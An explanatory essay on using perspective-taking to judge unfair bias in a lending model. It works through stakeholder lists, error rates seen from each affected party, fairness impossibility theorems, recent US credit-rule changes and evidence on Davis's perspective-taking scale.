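# Perspective-taking as a way to judge whether an algorithm's bias is unfair, and to whom

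## What perspective-taking is, and when a bias counts as unfair

Perspective-taking means imagining what another person thinks, feels or faces, without asking them. Psychologists have mostly studied it as a way to reduce prejudice or to get people to help each other. In *Towards Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), Giunchiglia, Otterbacher and colleagues proposed using it to judge when an algorithm's bias is unfair, and to whom.

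A lender might use a statistical model to decide on personal loans, and the model might refuse 40% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B. The person who has to judge whether that is unfair and, if so, to whom is called the assessor, and might be a regulator, an outside auditor or one of the lender's own staff. The people the model decides about are called the decision subjects.

### The gap and the verdict

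The 15-point gap is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups. Anyone with the lender's records can compute it and get the same number, whatever else they disagree about. A disparity is an unfair bias if, all reasons considered, it wrongs the people it disadvantages, which the records alone can't establish. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly distinguish the two. For instance, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias with a list that includes both "unjust" and "otherwise disparate" outcomes.

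The same gap can also arise in quite different situations. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 600 in group A and 800 in group B would repay. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the property the model predicts, is then 60% in group A and 80% in group B. Now suppose the model refuses 60 of the 600 good borrowers in group A and 80 of the 800 in group B. The wrongful denial rate, meaning the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, is 10% in both groups. If the model also refuses 85% of the future defaulters in each group, total refusals come to 400 in group A and 250 in group B, and the whole gap comes from the difference in base rates.

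But the model could also reach 400 refusals in group A by turning away 150 good borrowers and only 250 future defaulters. The headline gap is still 15 points, but the wrongful denial rate for group A is now 25%, against 10% for group B. That looks a lot worse. (Real assessors rarely get numbers this clean, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

Statistical controls help narrow down the explanations for a disparity. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that as of 2023 US lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in that lawsuit, so this is one side's summary. Even if it is accurate, it rules out some innocent explanations,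 and the assessor still has to say what is wrong with the ones that remain.

Giunchiglia and colleagues took a different route and made bias itself relative to an observer. In their framework each person *i* has a reference point *O<sub>i</sub>*, which is whatever she regards as normal. The bias she perceives in a system's output *a* is the distance between the two:

*PB<sub>i</sub>(a) = ‖a − O<sub>i</sub>‖*

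The distance is zero for a developer acting in good faith, because she built the system to match her own idea of normal. It will usually be more than zero for an observer with a different background. In the loan case, a developer who thinks refusals should depend on the risk of default might expect a 15-point gap and perceive no bias, while an observer who expects equal refusal rates perceives a 15-point bias.

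This explains reasonably well why two honest people can disagree about the same model, but it gives no way to tell which of them is right. Someone who thought group A should never get loans would also perceive a large bias, in the opposite direction. To show that the bias a person perceives is unfair to her, the assessor needs an account of what makes a disparity wrong.

### What could make a disparity wrong

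Philosophers have two leading answers to what makes discrimination wrong, harm and disrespect. On the first view, a discriminatory loan refusal is wrong because it harms people, who then borrow elsewhere at a worse rate or put off fixing the car they drive to work. Others locate the wrong in treating some people as if they counted for less, which could be wrong even when nobody ends up poorer. Both camps have claimed that ordinary people share their view, so Hallsson (2025), in *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?*, tested this by asking ordinary people to judge short descriptions of cases. They judged that both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. A survey can't settle the philosophical question, but this one means neither camp can cite common opinion as a reason to accept only its own answer.

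It is hard to call software disrespectful, because it has no attitude towards anyone. If the loan case involves disrespect, it is probably the lender's, for example if the lender learns that the model fails good borrowers in group A and uses it anyway.

A third candidate is the lack of a relevant justification. A lender has an obvious reason to ask about an applicant's debts, but not about their parents. Ordinary people seem to care a great deal about this. *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 US residents about an algorithm for hiring people to label photographs. Participants rated each piece of information the algorithm might use on how relevant it was, how much control a person has over it, and how fair it would be to use. On five-point scales, each extra point of relevance went with about 0.9 extra points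 of fairness, while control made no difference. Participants rated age and eyesight as the most relevant features for the job, even though people can't choose either. This was a small pilot about a low-stakes job, so I would not assume that the number carries over to loans.

The origin of the base rates may also matter. If fewer people in group A would repay because earlier lenders and employers shut the group out, refusing them now may add to an old wrong. The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this "compounding" a prior injustice. An abstract from the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) raises doubts about that idea and emphasizes future effects instead, arguing that a decision procedure can be wrong because it keeps a group's status and opportunities low. Either concern would apply even in the version of the loan case where wrongful denial rates are equal.

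All of this assumes that the complaint is about comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates the complaint "you treated me worse than others" from the complaint "you did not treat me as you should". An applicant who is refused a loan might object that the lender used records she could neither see nor correct. Closing the gap between groups would not resolve her complaint, since a lender can treat everyone equally badly. Some scholars wouldn't call this a complaint about fairness, but an assessor who imagines her situation is quite likely to notice it.

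### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a lending model marks applicants down for their race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group much more than others, without a legitimate reason for the rule. A lending model that doesn't use race but marks applicants down for their postcode might have a disparate impact, depending on the size of the effect and how well the lender can justify using postcodes.

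Federal credit rules recognised both for nearly fifty years, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those rules, dropped disparate impact in April 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), using a neutral criterion breaks the credit law only if the lender intentionally uses it as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The agency argued that the statute has no wording about effects. It also worried that liability for effects would push lenders to consider race and sex to avoid lawsuits. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, and many commenters argued that impact claims matter more as lenders turn to AI.

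The rule's official commentary also says that credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. Together, these two positions make a lender's model very hard to challenge under this statute unless someone can show intent.

Other laws still prohibit more than the credit rule does. The Supreme Court has allowed impact claims in employment and housing, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. The suit that Rouzer describes, filed on October 29, 2026, is the second against the credit rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

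So an assessor can't just ask lawyers whether a bias is unfair. The new rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A model running that week would have refused the same people on the 20th and the 21st, so if it wronged them before the rule changed, it still wronged them afterward.

### Imagining a view, feeling for someone, and asking

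Perspective-taking is different from sympathy, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) distinguish it from empathic concern, the compassion people feel for someone in difficulty. An assessor may work out why a refused applicant is angry without feeling any compassion for him, or feel terrible for him without knowing what is bothering him.

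Experimenters usually prompt perspective-taking with a few lines of instructions before participants learn about a person in trouble. In one of the two main versions, imagine-other, they ask participants to picture how that person experiences the situation. One widely used wording is "try to imagine how the person being interviewed feels about what has happened". In the other, imagine-self, they ask participants to put themselves in the person's place, with wording such as "try to imagine how you yourself would feel". For the loan model, the imagine-other version might be "picture how this applicant feels on reading the refusal", and the imagine-self version "picture how you would feel if the lender refused you".

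Myers, Laurent and Hodges (2014), in *Perspective taking instructions and self-other overlap*, found that imagine-self instructions produce more self-other overlap, which is the degree to which someone sees another person as having the same traits as themselves. That could mislead a well-paid assessor. If she imagines herself without the loan, she may assume she still has her own savings and picture a minor annoyance.

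Neither version seems to reliably increase compassion. McAuliffe and colleagues pooled 177 results from 85 papers and found that "imagine" instructions did not significantly raise empathic concern above what people felt with no instructions. This finding is about imagine-other, since only three studies had made that comparison for imagine-self, too few to pool. Telling people to stay objective and detached did lower concern. Many auditors would describe their job in roughly those words, so asking them to imagine the applicant might mostly undo a habit of detachment. That is a guess, since the participants in these experiments were mostly college students hearing about one distressed person, whereas auditors read tables.

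Perspective-getting is learning another person's view by asking them. Here the assessor phones some of the refused applicants. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, argues that successful understanding comes from asking people rather than imagining their views. Asking takes more work, and the lender has to share some applicants' phone numbers.

### Noticing, accuracy and fair judgment

Perspective-taking might help the assessor in three ways. It might help her notice a harm she would otherwise miss, such as an applicant losing a job because he couldn't repair his car. It might help her understand accurately what applicants think, for example that they mind the missing explanation more than the refusal. Or it might help her judge the model more fairly. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, but much of the enthusiasm for perspective-taking depends on treating it as if it were.

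*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that found no consistent sign that perspective-taking improves the accuracy of people's judgments about others. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and perspective-taking weakens that habit. This helps only if a more accurate judgment replaces the assumption, which depends on how alike the two people are. Married couples tend to have similar tastes, and in one earlier experiment spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their partner agreed with them.

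Perspective-taking can also make people feel more without improving their judgment. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases against American Indians* reports this result from a museum and a laboratory. An assessor who finished such an exercise moved and upset would have good reason to think it had worked, even if their biases were unchanged.

The review *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* notes that studies typically measure how intensely people take another's perspective, but not what they conclude from it. Self-report questionnaires have the same limit, including the seven-item perspective-taking (PT) scale in Mark Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

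Researchers can check the accuracy of perspective-taking by asking the other person what they think, but they have no comparable way to check whether a judgment is fair. If assessors call a model discriminatory more often after imagining the refused applicant, their judgments have shifted, but they have improved only if the model really was unfair. An experiment can show improvement only if it starts from cases where the right verdict is already clear, or from a standard that people on both sides accept.

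### How much of the evidence is about algorithms

Most of what can be said about perspective-taking and algorithms rests on research into people's attitudes to other people. Giunchiglia and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but no experiment of their own, and the psychology they cite is about attitudes to African Americans, an Asian character in a story, and members of other groups.

Some experiments on algorithms come close to perspective-taking without instructing participants to do it. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald studied an employment agency that allocates places in job coaching. They showed participants a framework describing what the decisions are worth to each affected group, which an assessor would otherwise have to imagine.

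In their main experiment, Estornell and colleagues asked 114 "selectors" to choose between hiring algorithms. They told 1,404 "workers" that one of those algorithms had decided whether they got a small paid task, though the researchers actually hired at random. Selectors strongly preferred the most accurate algorithm, which used the occupation and income of a worker's parents, and they generally judged it fairer too. Workers who got the task hardly cared which algorithm had picked them, but those who didn't get it were less willing to share a bonus with the selector when they believed the algorithm had used their parents' details.

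Hired workers were also more positive about the task overall. This fits the outcome favourability effect, in which people tend to rate a system as fairer when it decides in their favour.

This is good evidence that people in different positions judge fairness differently. But the workers believed their position was real, and nobody asked the selectors to imagine being in it. The experiment did not test whether a selector who tried would arrive at the workers' view or at an invented version of it.

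## Listing who is affected and restating the errors from each side

An assessor first lists the people a model affects, because she can't imagine the view of someone she has overlooked. For each of them, she then writes down the question they would ask about the model's errors. This work is mostly paperwork and arithmetic, and she does it before trying to imagine how anyone feels.

### Who goes on the list

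The list starts with the people who make the decisions. For a loan model, these are the managers who bought it, the developers who built it and the loan officers who act on its scores. Next come the decision subjects, both approved and refused applicants. An approved applicant who later defaults is easy to forget because he got what he asked for, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that a loan can damage the credit score of someone who can't repay it.

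The hardest people to list are those who are affected but aren't in the data. A refused applicant's brother may lend her the money instead. If two relatives both borrow, refusing one of them can make it harder for the other to repay, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard ways of evaluating a model miss this because they treat each decision as separate. Other people are missing because they never applied. If a lender advertises only in rich neighbourhoods, or its staff discourage some people from applying, the lender can be unfair even if its model treats every applicant fairly.

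*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) discusses why lists leave such people off. A stakeholder, broadly defined, is anyone who can affect a system or be affected by it. Projects usually consult stakeholders with a clear and direct connection to the system, such as parents for a child-welfare algorithm. People with an indirect connection are harder to reason about, and developers rarely meet them. The paper also raises the opposite worry, that everyone might count as a stakeholder once a system is open to the public.

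An assessor can reasonably stop adding people to the list when she can no longer name a specific way a different decision would change their lives, since a list of everyone is no use to her. By this test, she would include the applicant's brother, but she would include "society" only if she could say which part of it would be affected and how.

She should also split any group whose members fare differently. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for setting school start times in Boston. Its aims were to cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of children of different ages. The design didn't account for families with children at different schools. The new times would have put an extra burden on them, especially on lower-income parents who couldn't change their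 working hours, and the tool failed for lack of support. Parents would presumably have been on any list of those affected, but listing them as one group wouldn't have shown that some would be hurt more than others.

Discrimination can also affect specifically people who belong to two groups at once. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who analysed failed lawsuits by Black women against employers. The women couldn't establish sex discrimination because white women weren't affected, or race discrimination because Black men weren't affected. An audit that checked a loan model for bias by race and sex separately could miss discrimination against Black women for the same reason.

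Loans can also sensibly be split by purpose. Refusing someone a loan for education will probably change their life more than refusing them a similar sum for a holiday home, but an error rate counts the two refusals equally.

Splitting borrowers into many groups makes each group small. If an assessor divides 600 good borrowers by two sexes, five age bands and six loan purposes, she gets 60 groups averaging ten people each, and one extra refusal moves a typical group's refusal rate by ten percentage points. So it makes more sense to split where she has reason to expect a difference than to try every combination.

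### ECHO, a method for finding people and harms

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, in *ECHO*, propose a more systematic way to do this. They divide stakeholders into active ones, who specify, build or operate a system, and passive ones, whom it affects but who have no hand in it. Their method has four phases:

1. A language model drafts a list of stakeholders, which the researchers refine.
2. The researchers use the language model to write vignettes, which are short fictional scenarios. Each pairs one stakeholder with a system that has one kind of bias.
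3. Annotators choose, from a fixed list, the harms that this stakeholder would be likely to suffer.
4. The researchers put the answers in a grid called an ethical matrix, with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of bias.

The language model was given one hand-written example, a list of who is affected when a bank uses AI to screen loan applicants. It names the applicants, applicants from racial and ethnic minorities, women applicants, applicants' family and friends, the bank, its employees, other banks, the developers, and society. Someone assessing a loan model could start from this list, although it has no entry for people who never applied.

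Given that example, GPT-4 produced 13 roles for a hiring system, from company executives to labour unions. To keep the survey manageable, the researchers used only four: the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. This removed applicants' families, existing employees and everyone else with an indirect connection before any annotator had considered how the system might harm them.

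The annotators were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and related subjects, plus ChatGPT-4. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each. In one vignette, a company had trained its hiring system mostly on men from elite universities. The researchers gave annotators an imagine-self instruction, asking which harms they would be most likely to face as a job applicant. Eleven of 19 chose the loss of an opportunity. From the company's position, 13 of 19 chose the same harm, apparently because the company would miss good candidates.

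That seems plausible, but the method is better at producing ideas than at ranking them. Each hiring vignette got between 14 and 19 answers. Only one of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder gave strong evidence that people expected different harms from different biases. About two annotators in 17 thought that a hiring system with unrepresentative data would expose its developer to "technology-facilitated violence", which was enough for the association to pass the paper's statistical screen. Tantalaki and colleagues attribute such answers to confusion between categories of harm. The students were also mostly imagining jobs they had never held.

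An assessor can use ECHO to add people to her list and to collect harms worth looking for. She needs another way to find out how likely and serious each harm is, a question Tantalaki and colleagues leave to later discussion with experts and stakeholders.

### Matching each person to an error rate

The practice of tying error measures to particular people goes back to a 2018 fairness conference tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Researchers had by then proposed many mathematical definitions of a fair model. In *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, Narayanan (2018) argued that looking for the one true definition was a mistake. In his view, each definition has values built into it, so having many is good, and technical arguments can't settle a moral debate.

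One of his examples was COMPAS, a program US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that among defendants labelled high risk, about the same proportion of each race went on to reoffend.

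According to *TL;DS*, a set of notes on the tutorial, Narayanan explained the dispute by asking who would care about each number. A decision-maker wants to know how many of the people she labels high risk will reoffend. A defendant wants to know how likely the program is to label him high risk by mistake. Society might ask whether the group the program selects is demographically balanced.

Mitchell and colleagues generalize this point. Some measures start from the outcome, such as how many of the people who would repay get a loan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these fit the perspective of the people the model evaluates. Other measures start from the decision, such as how many of the people who get a loan repay it. These fit the perspective of the decision-maker, who knows what she decided but not yet how it will turn out.

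The meaning of "positive" can change between courts and loans. For COMPAS, a positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive hurts the defendant. For a loan model, a positive is usually a prediction that someone will repay, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a good borrower whom the lender refuses. An auditor who followed the COMPAS example and checked such a lender's false positive rate would miss the good borrowers who were refused.

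### The loan example from five positions

This new version of the loan example also uses invented numbers. Each group has 1,000 applicants. This time group B has the lower base rate, and the model refuses its members more often.

| | Group A, approved | Group A, refused | Group B, approved | Group B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 720 | 80 | 450 | 150 |
| Would default | 80 | 120 | 50 | 350 |
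| Total | 800 | 200 | 500 | 500 |

Five people could ask five different questions about these figures.

| Who is asking | Their question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | How many of the people we approve will repay? | 90% (720 of 800) | 90% (450 of 500) |
| An applicant who would repay | How likely is the model to refuse me? | 10% (80 of 800) | 25% (150 of 600) |
| An applicant who knows only that the model refused her | How likely is it that the refusal was a mistake? | 40% (80 of 200) | 30% (150 of 500) |
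| An applicant who can't repay | How likely is the lender to give me a loan anyway? | 40% (80 of 200) | 12.5% (50 of 400) |
| Someone who hasn't applied yet | How often does the model approve people from my group? | 80% (800 of 1,000) | 50% (500 of 1,000) |

The model treats the two groups identically by the lender's measure, but a creditworthy applicant would disagree because the wrongful denial rate in group B is two and a half times the rate in group A.

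Among refused applicants, though, group A has more to complain about. Most people in group A would repay, so when the model refuses one of them, there is a fair chance it has refused a good borrower. Group B has more applicants who would default, and they make up most of its refusals.

For applicants who can't repay, which group the model benefits more depends on whether the loan is good for them. If the loan leaves them with debt collectors and a ruined credit record, the model does more damage in group A, where it lends to 40% of them. If they badly need the cash and would accept the consequences, group A benefits more.

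The last row makes Narayanan's "society" more specific. A member of group B wondering whether to apply has a definite interest in the approval rate, and a 50% chance might put her off.

### What the person knows and what she deserves

An assessor told to "put yourself in the refused applicant's place" therefore still doesn't know which figure to look at. Suppose the assessor imagines a woman from group B opening a refusal letter. If the woman would have repaid, the comparison is 25% against 10%, and group B is worse off. If she has only the letter to go on, it is 30% against 40%, and group A is worse off. If she would have defaulted, the refusal may even have benefited her. The letter is the same in every case, so the assessor has to specify what the woman knows and whether she deserved the loan before the instruction has a definite meaning.

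This also complicates the division Mitchell and colleagues draw. A refused applicant who knows only the decision has to start from it, just as the lender does, so measures that start from the decision are relevant to more than decision-makers. A lender worried about losing business would also care about the wrongful denial rate, since the 150 good borrowers it refuses in group B are lost customers.

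An assessor who leaves the instruction vague will probably imagine a deserving applicant, because that person's complaint is the easiest to picture. But most refused applicants in this example would have defaulted (120 of 200 in group A and 350 of 500 in group B). A full description is safer, such as "an applicant from group B who would repay the loan and has no way to prove it".

### Which of these figures a lender can calculate

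The lender's own records give only two of the five rows, the repayment rate among approved borrowers and the approval rate. The other three depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders face the same problem when they build their models, which they often have to estimate from accepted applicants only and then apply to everyone, according to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026). The repayment rate among approved borrowers, which answers the lender's own question, is therefore one of the easiest figures to produce, and here it is the only one that shows no disparity.

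Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways around the gap, neither of them very good. Analysts can extend the patterns they see among approved applicants to refused ones, but this is guesswork for any kind of applicant the lender has never approved. Or they can trust the earlier decisions and assume that all applicants of those kinds would have defaulted, which would hide the wrongful denials the assessor is looking for. A lender could also approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse and see who repays. This would give a real estimate, but the lender would make some bad loans.

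### Why the rows can't all match

As long as the base rates differ, the lender cannot make the groups match in every row by improving the model. Even a perfect model would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the last row would still show a gap. The first four rows could match, but only if the model made no mistakes.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with a single equation. In a slightly different notation, it is:

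*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR*

For the loan model, the symbols mean the following:

- *p* is the group's base rate of repayment.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves. It equals 1 minus the wrongful denial rate.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of future defaulters whom the model approves.

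The equation is just bookkeeping. In a group of *N* people, the model approves *TPR × p × N* good borrowers and *FPR × (1 − p) × N* future defaulters. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the number of approved good borrowers has to give *(1 − PPV)/PPV*, and rearranging that gives the equation. It works for both groups:

- Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.4, or 40%.
- Group B: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

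The first term is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, and no change to the model can alter it. Suppose the lender gets better at recognising good borrowers in group B and approves 90% of them, as it does in group A, while 90% of the people it approves still repay. The false positive rate in group B is then 1.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9, or 15%, still far below group A's 40%.

The lender could instead equalize error rates by approving 90% of good borrowers and 40% of future defaulters in group B as well. It would then approve 540 + 160 = 700 people in group B, of whom only 77% would repay, so the gap would move to the lender's row. Changing the approval threshold also changes who bears the errors, and the assessor has to weigh the resulting complaints.

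The equation does allow an exception. If every approved borrower repays, *PPV* is 1 and the middle term is zero, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever the base rates are. A very cautious lender could approve half the good borrowers in each group and no future defaulters, and three of the first four rows would match. But 400 of the 600 refusals in group A would be mistakes (67%), compared with 300 of the 700 in group B (43%). To close that gap as well, the model would have to approve every good borrower, so it would make no errors at all.

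Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a score between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that scores match actual repayment rates in each group. For example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. The second is that borrowers who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for borrowers who default. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

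Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that is easy to follow with the loan figures. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages are 0.8 and 0.6. Let *y* be the average score of good borrowers and *x* the average score of future defaulters, the same in both groups. Then:

*0.8 = 0.8y + 0.2x*

*0.6 = 0.6y + 0.4x*

Subtracting one from the other gives *0.2 = 0.2(y − x)*, so *y − x = 1*. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every good borrower must score 1 and every future defaulter must score 0.

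Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help the lender much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't help either, because the theorem also applies to human judgments.

Bargh (2026) explains in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that equal approval rates can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's approval rate is *p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR*. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates (*p*), their approval rates can match only when *TPR* equals *FPR*. The model would then approve future defaulters at the same rate as good borrowers, which is no better than choosing at random.

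The COMPAS dispute was an example of this. In the data Chouldechova analysed, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Given Northpointe's result and those base rates, some gap in error rates of the kind ProPublica reported was unavoidable. Northpointe couldn't have removed the gap by adjusting the program without giving up the equality it was defending. That doesn't make the gap fair, and Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept.

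### Questioning the base rates and the list of questions

All of this takes the base rates as given, and they may be wrong. *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), a second set of notes on Narayanan's tutorial, lists three common explanations for a difference in base rates: measurement bias, historical prejudice and intrinsic differences between groups. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of measurement bias in lending. Some repayment records cover only formal banks, and immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their borrowing informally. Their members can therefore look less likely to repay than they are.

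A mistake like this could greatly change the wrongful denial rate. Suppose that 100 of the 350 refused people in group B whom the table counts as future defaulters would in fact have repaid. Then 250 of 700 good borrowers were refused, and the wrongful denial rate is 36% instead of 25%. The lender's figure stays at 90%, because none of those 100 people got a loan.

Smola and Smola also prove a more general theorem, which gives their paper its title. Whenever the data on two groups differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite checklist will fail some other test, even if the base rates are equal. Most of the possible tests would interest no one, though, because the theorem allows a test to compare almost any feature of the data. If an assessor writes her questions from a list of the people affected, each question at least concerns someone with a stake in the answer.

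Those people may not agree on which question matters most. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a model that scores reports of child maltreatment. The participants slightly preferred equal error rates to equal rates of high-risk predictions or to keeping attributes such as race out of the model. They mostly disagreed with each other about whether the model should treat specific pairs of cases alike. The stakeholders in *I think this is fair* (2025) also chose different metrics when they assessed an AI system, and many combined two or three into a measure of their own.

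## Choosing the assessors: what Davis's perspective-taking scale measures

Once the list of people and questions is ready, the lender has to choose assessors to imagine those people's perspectives. Suppose it needs five assessors and twenty employees volunteer. A manager might give all twenty a questionnaire about perspective-taking, which takes only a few minutes, and appoint the five with the highest scores.

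The likely choice is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980 and which remains one of the most common questionnaires on empathy. It has 28 statements, and people rate how well each one describes them, from 0 to 4. The statements form four subscales of seven:

- **Perspective-taking (PT):** trying to see things from other people's point of view.
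- **Empathic concern:** feeling warmth and compassion for people who are having a bad time.
- **Personal distress:** becoming anxious or helpless when other people are in trouble.
- **Fantasy:** getting absorbed in the characters of novels, plays and films.

Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, criticized earlier questionnaires for combining thinking and feeling into one score. Someone who understood other people but rarely felt for them could get the same score as someone who felt for them strongly but understood them poorly. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) avoids this by scoring each subscale separately.

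### The seven statements and how to score them

Agreeing with five of the PT statements raises the score. These statements describe someone who believes every question has two sides and tries to look at both, considers everyone's position in a disagreement before deciding, and tries to understand friends by "imagining how things look from their perspective". They also try to put themselves in the shoes of anyone who has upset them and, before criticising somebody, to "imagine how I would feel if I were in their place".

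Agreeing with either of the other two items lowers the score. One is that the person sometimes finds it hard to see another's point of view, and the other is that they don't spend much time on other people's arguments when they are sure they're right.

Suppose a volunteer gives the first five statements scores of 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3, which add up to 15. She gives the two reversed statements scores of 1 and 2. The scorer subtracts each of these from 4, giving 3 and 2, so her total is 20 out of a possible 28.

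A score of 20 is slightly above average. Konrath's *A critical analysis of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index* (2013) gives averages for nearly 82,000 American adults who took the scale online. Converted to the 0–28 range, their mean was about 18.6 and the standard deviation about 5.3, so roughly 60% of them scored below 20.

The seven statements don't all describe the same activity. The one about criticising somebody is close to an imagine-self instruction, while the one about friends is closer to imagine-other. The one about other people's arguments is about listening, which has more to do with perspective-getting. Konrath also notes that the other person varies between statements, sometimes a friend and sometimes nobody in particular. None of the statements mentions a stranger the respondent knows only from a row in a table, which is usually all an auditor sees of a loan applicant.

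### How consistent the scores are

Davis tested the final version on 1,161 students at the University of Texas. The PT scale's internal consistency was 0.75 among men and 0.78 among women. This figure approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) reports values of 0.80 to 0.83 in more recent samples, which is respectable for seven statements.

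The scores are less stable over time. Davis gave the questionnaire twice to another 109 students, 60 to 75 days apart. The correlation between their two PT scores was 0.61 for men and 0.62 for women, the lowest of the four subscales. Given the spread of scores Konrath reports for American students, about a third of people's scores would change by more than four points in two months without any training. If the manager repeated the test in the spring, some of the five appointees would probably lose their places.

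In a larger study three years later, *Measuring individual differences in empathy*, Davis (1983) gave the IRI to 677 men and 667 women, all undergraduates, and compared their scores with older empathy questionnaires and with measures of self-esteem, emotionality and social functioning. PT scores correlated with an existing measure of cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel), while empathic concern correlated with a measure of emotional empathy. High PT scorers also tended to have higher self-esteem and healthier relationships, while people who scored high on personal distress showed the opposite pattern.

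The 1980 data had already shown that the subscales overlap only modestly. PT scores correlated at about 0.3 with empathic concern and somewhat negatively with personal distress (−0.16 for men and −0.29 for women). So a volunteer with a high PT score is a little more likely than average to be compassionate and a little less likely to panic. This is reasonable evidence that the scale measures a distinct part of how people describe themselves, but the manager can't tell from it whether those descriptions are accurate.

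### Whether high scorers understand people better

As far as anyone can measure, people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy mostly don't reflect how well they do on tasks that require it. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, combined 85 studies that compared the two, with 14,327 participants, and found that the self-reports explained about 1% of the variation in performance. Self-reports of emotional empathy predicted performance about as well, even though those scales don't ask about understanding at all.

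Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. If scores and ability both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two volunteers would also be the better judge of other people about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The five highest scorers out of twenty would average about the 55th percentile for ability.

That analysis covered many questionnaires, but Sunahara and colleagues looked specifically at the PT scale. They pooled three studies with 2,376 participants, each of whom did some of the tasks below. The figures are standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations.

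| Task | Participants | Link with PT score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion shown by a walking figure made of points of light | 1,756 | 0.07, not significant after controls |
| Name the emotion in a photograph of a face | 384 | None |
| Choose the word that fits a photograph of someone's eyes | 1,473 | 0.11, or 0.07 after controls |
| Rate from moment to moment how a speaker in a video feels | 841 | None |

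The video task is the closest to an assessor's work. The speakers described good or bad events in their lives and had already rated their own feelings throughout, so the researchers could compare each participant's ratings with the speaker's. High PT scorers were no more accurate than anyone else. In the face task, they were less accurate when the face was neutral, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

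The controls in the table included alexithymia, difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings, which predicted performance on the eyes task better than the PT scale did (−0.19 against 0.07). A manager choosing assessors by questionnaire would therefore have done better to ask volunteers about their own emotions, but even this association is far too weak to justify appointing or rejecting anyone.

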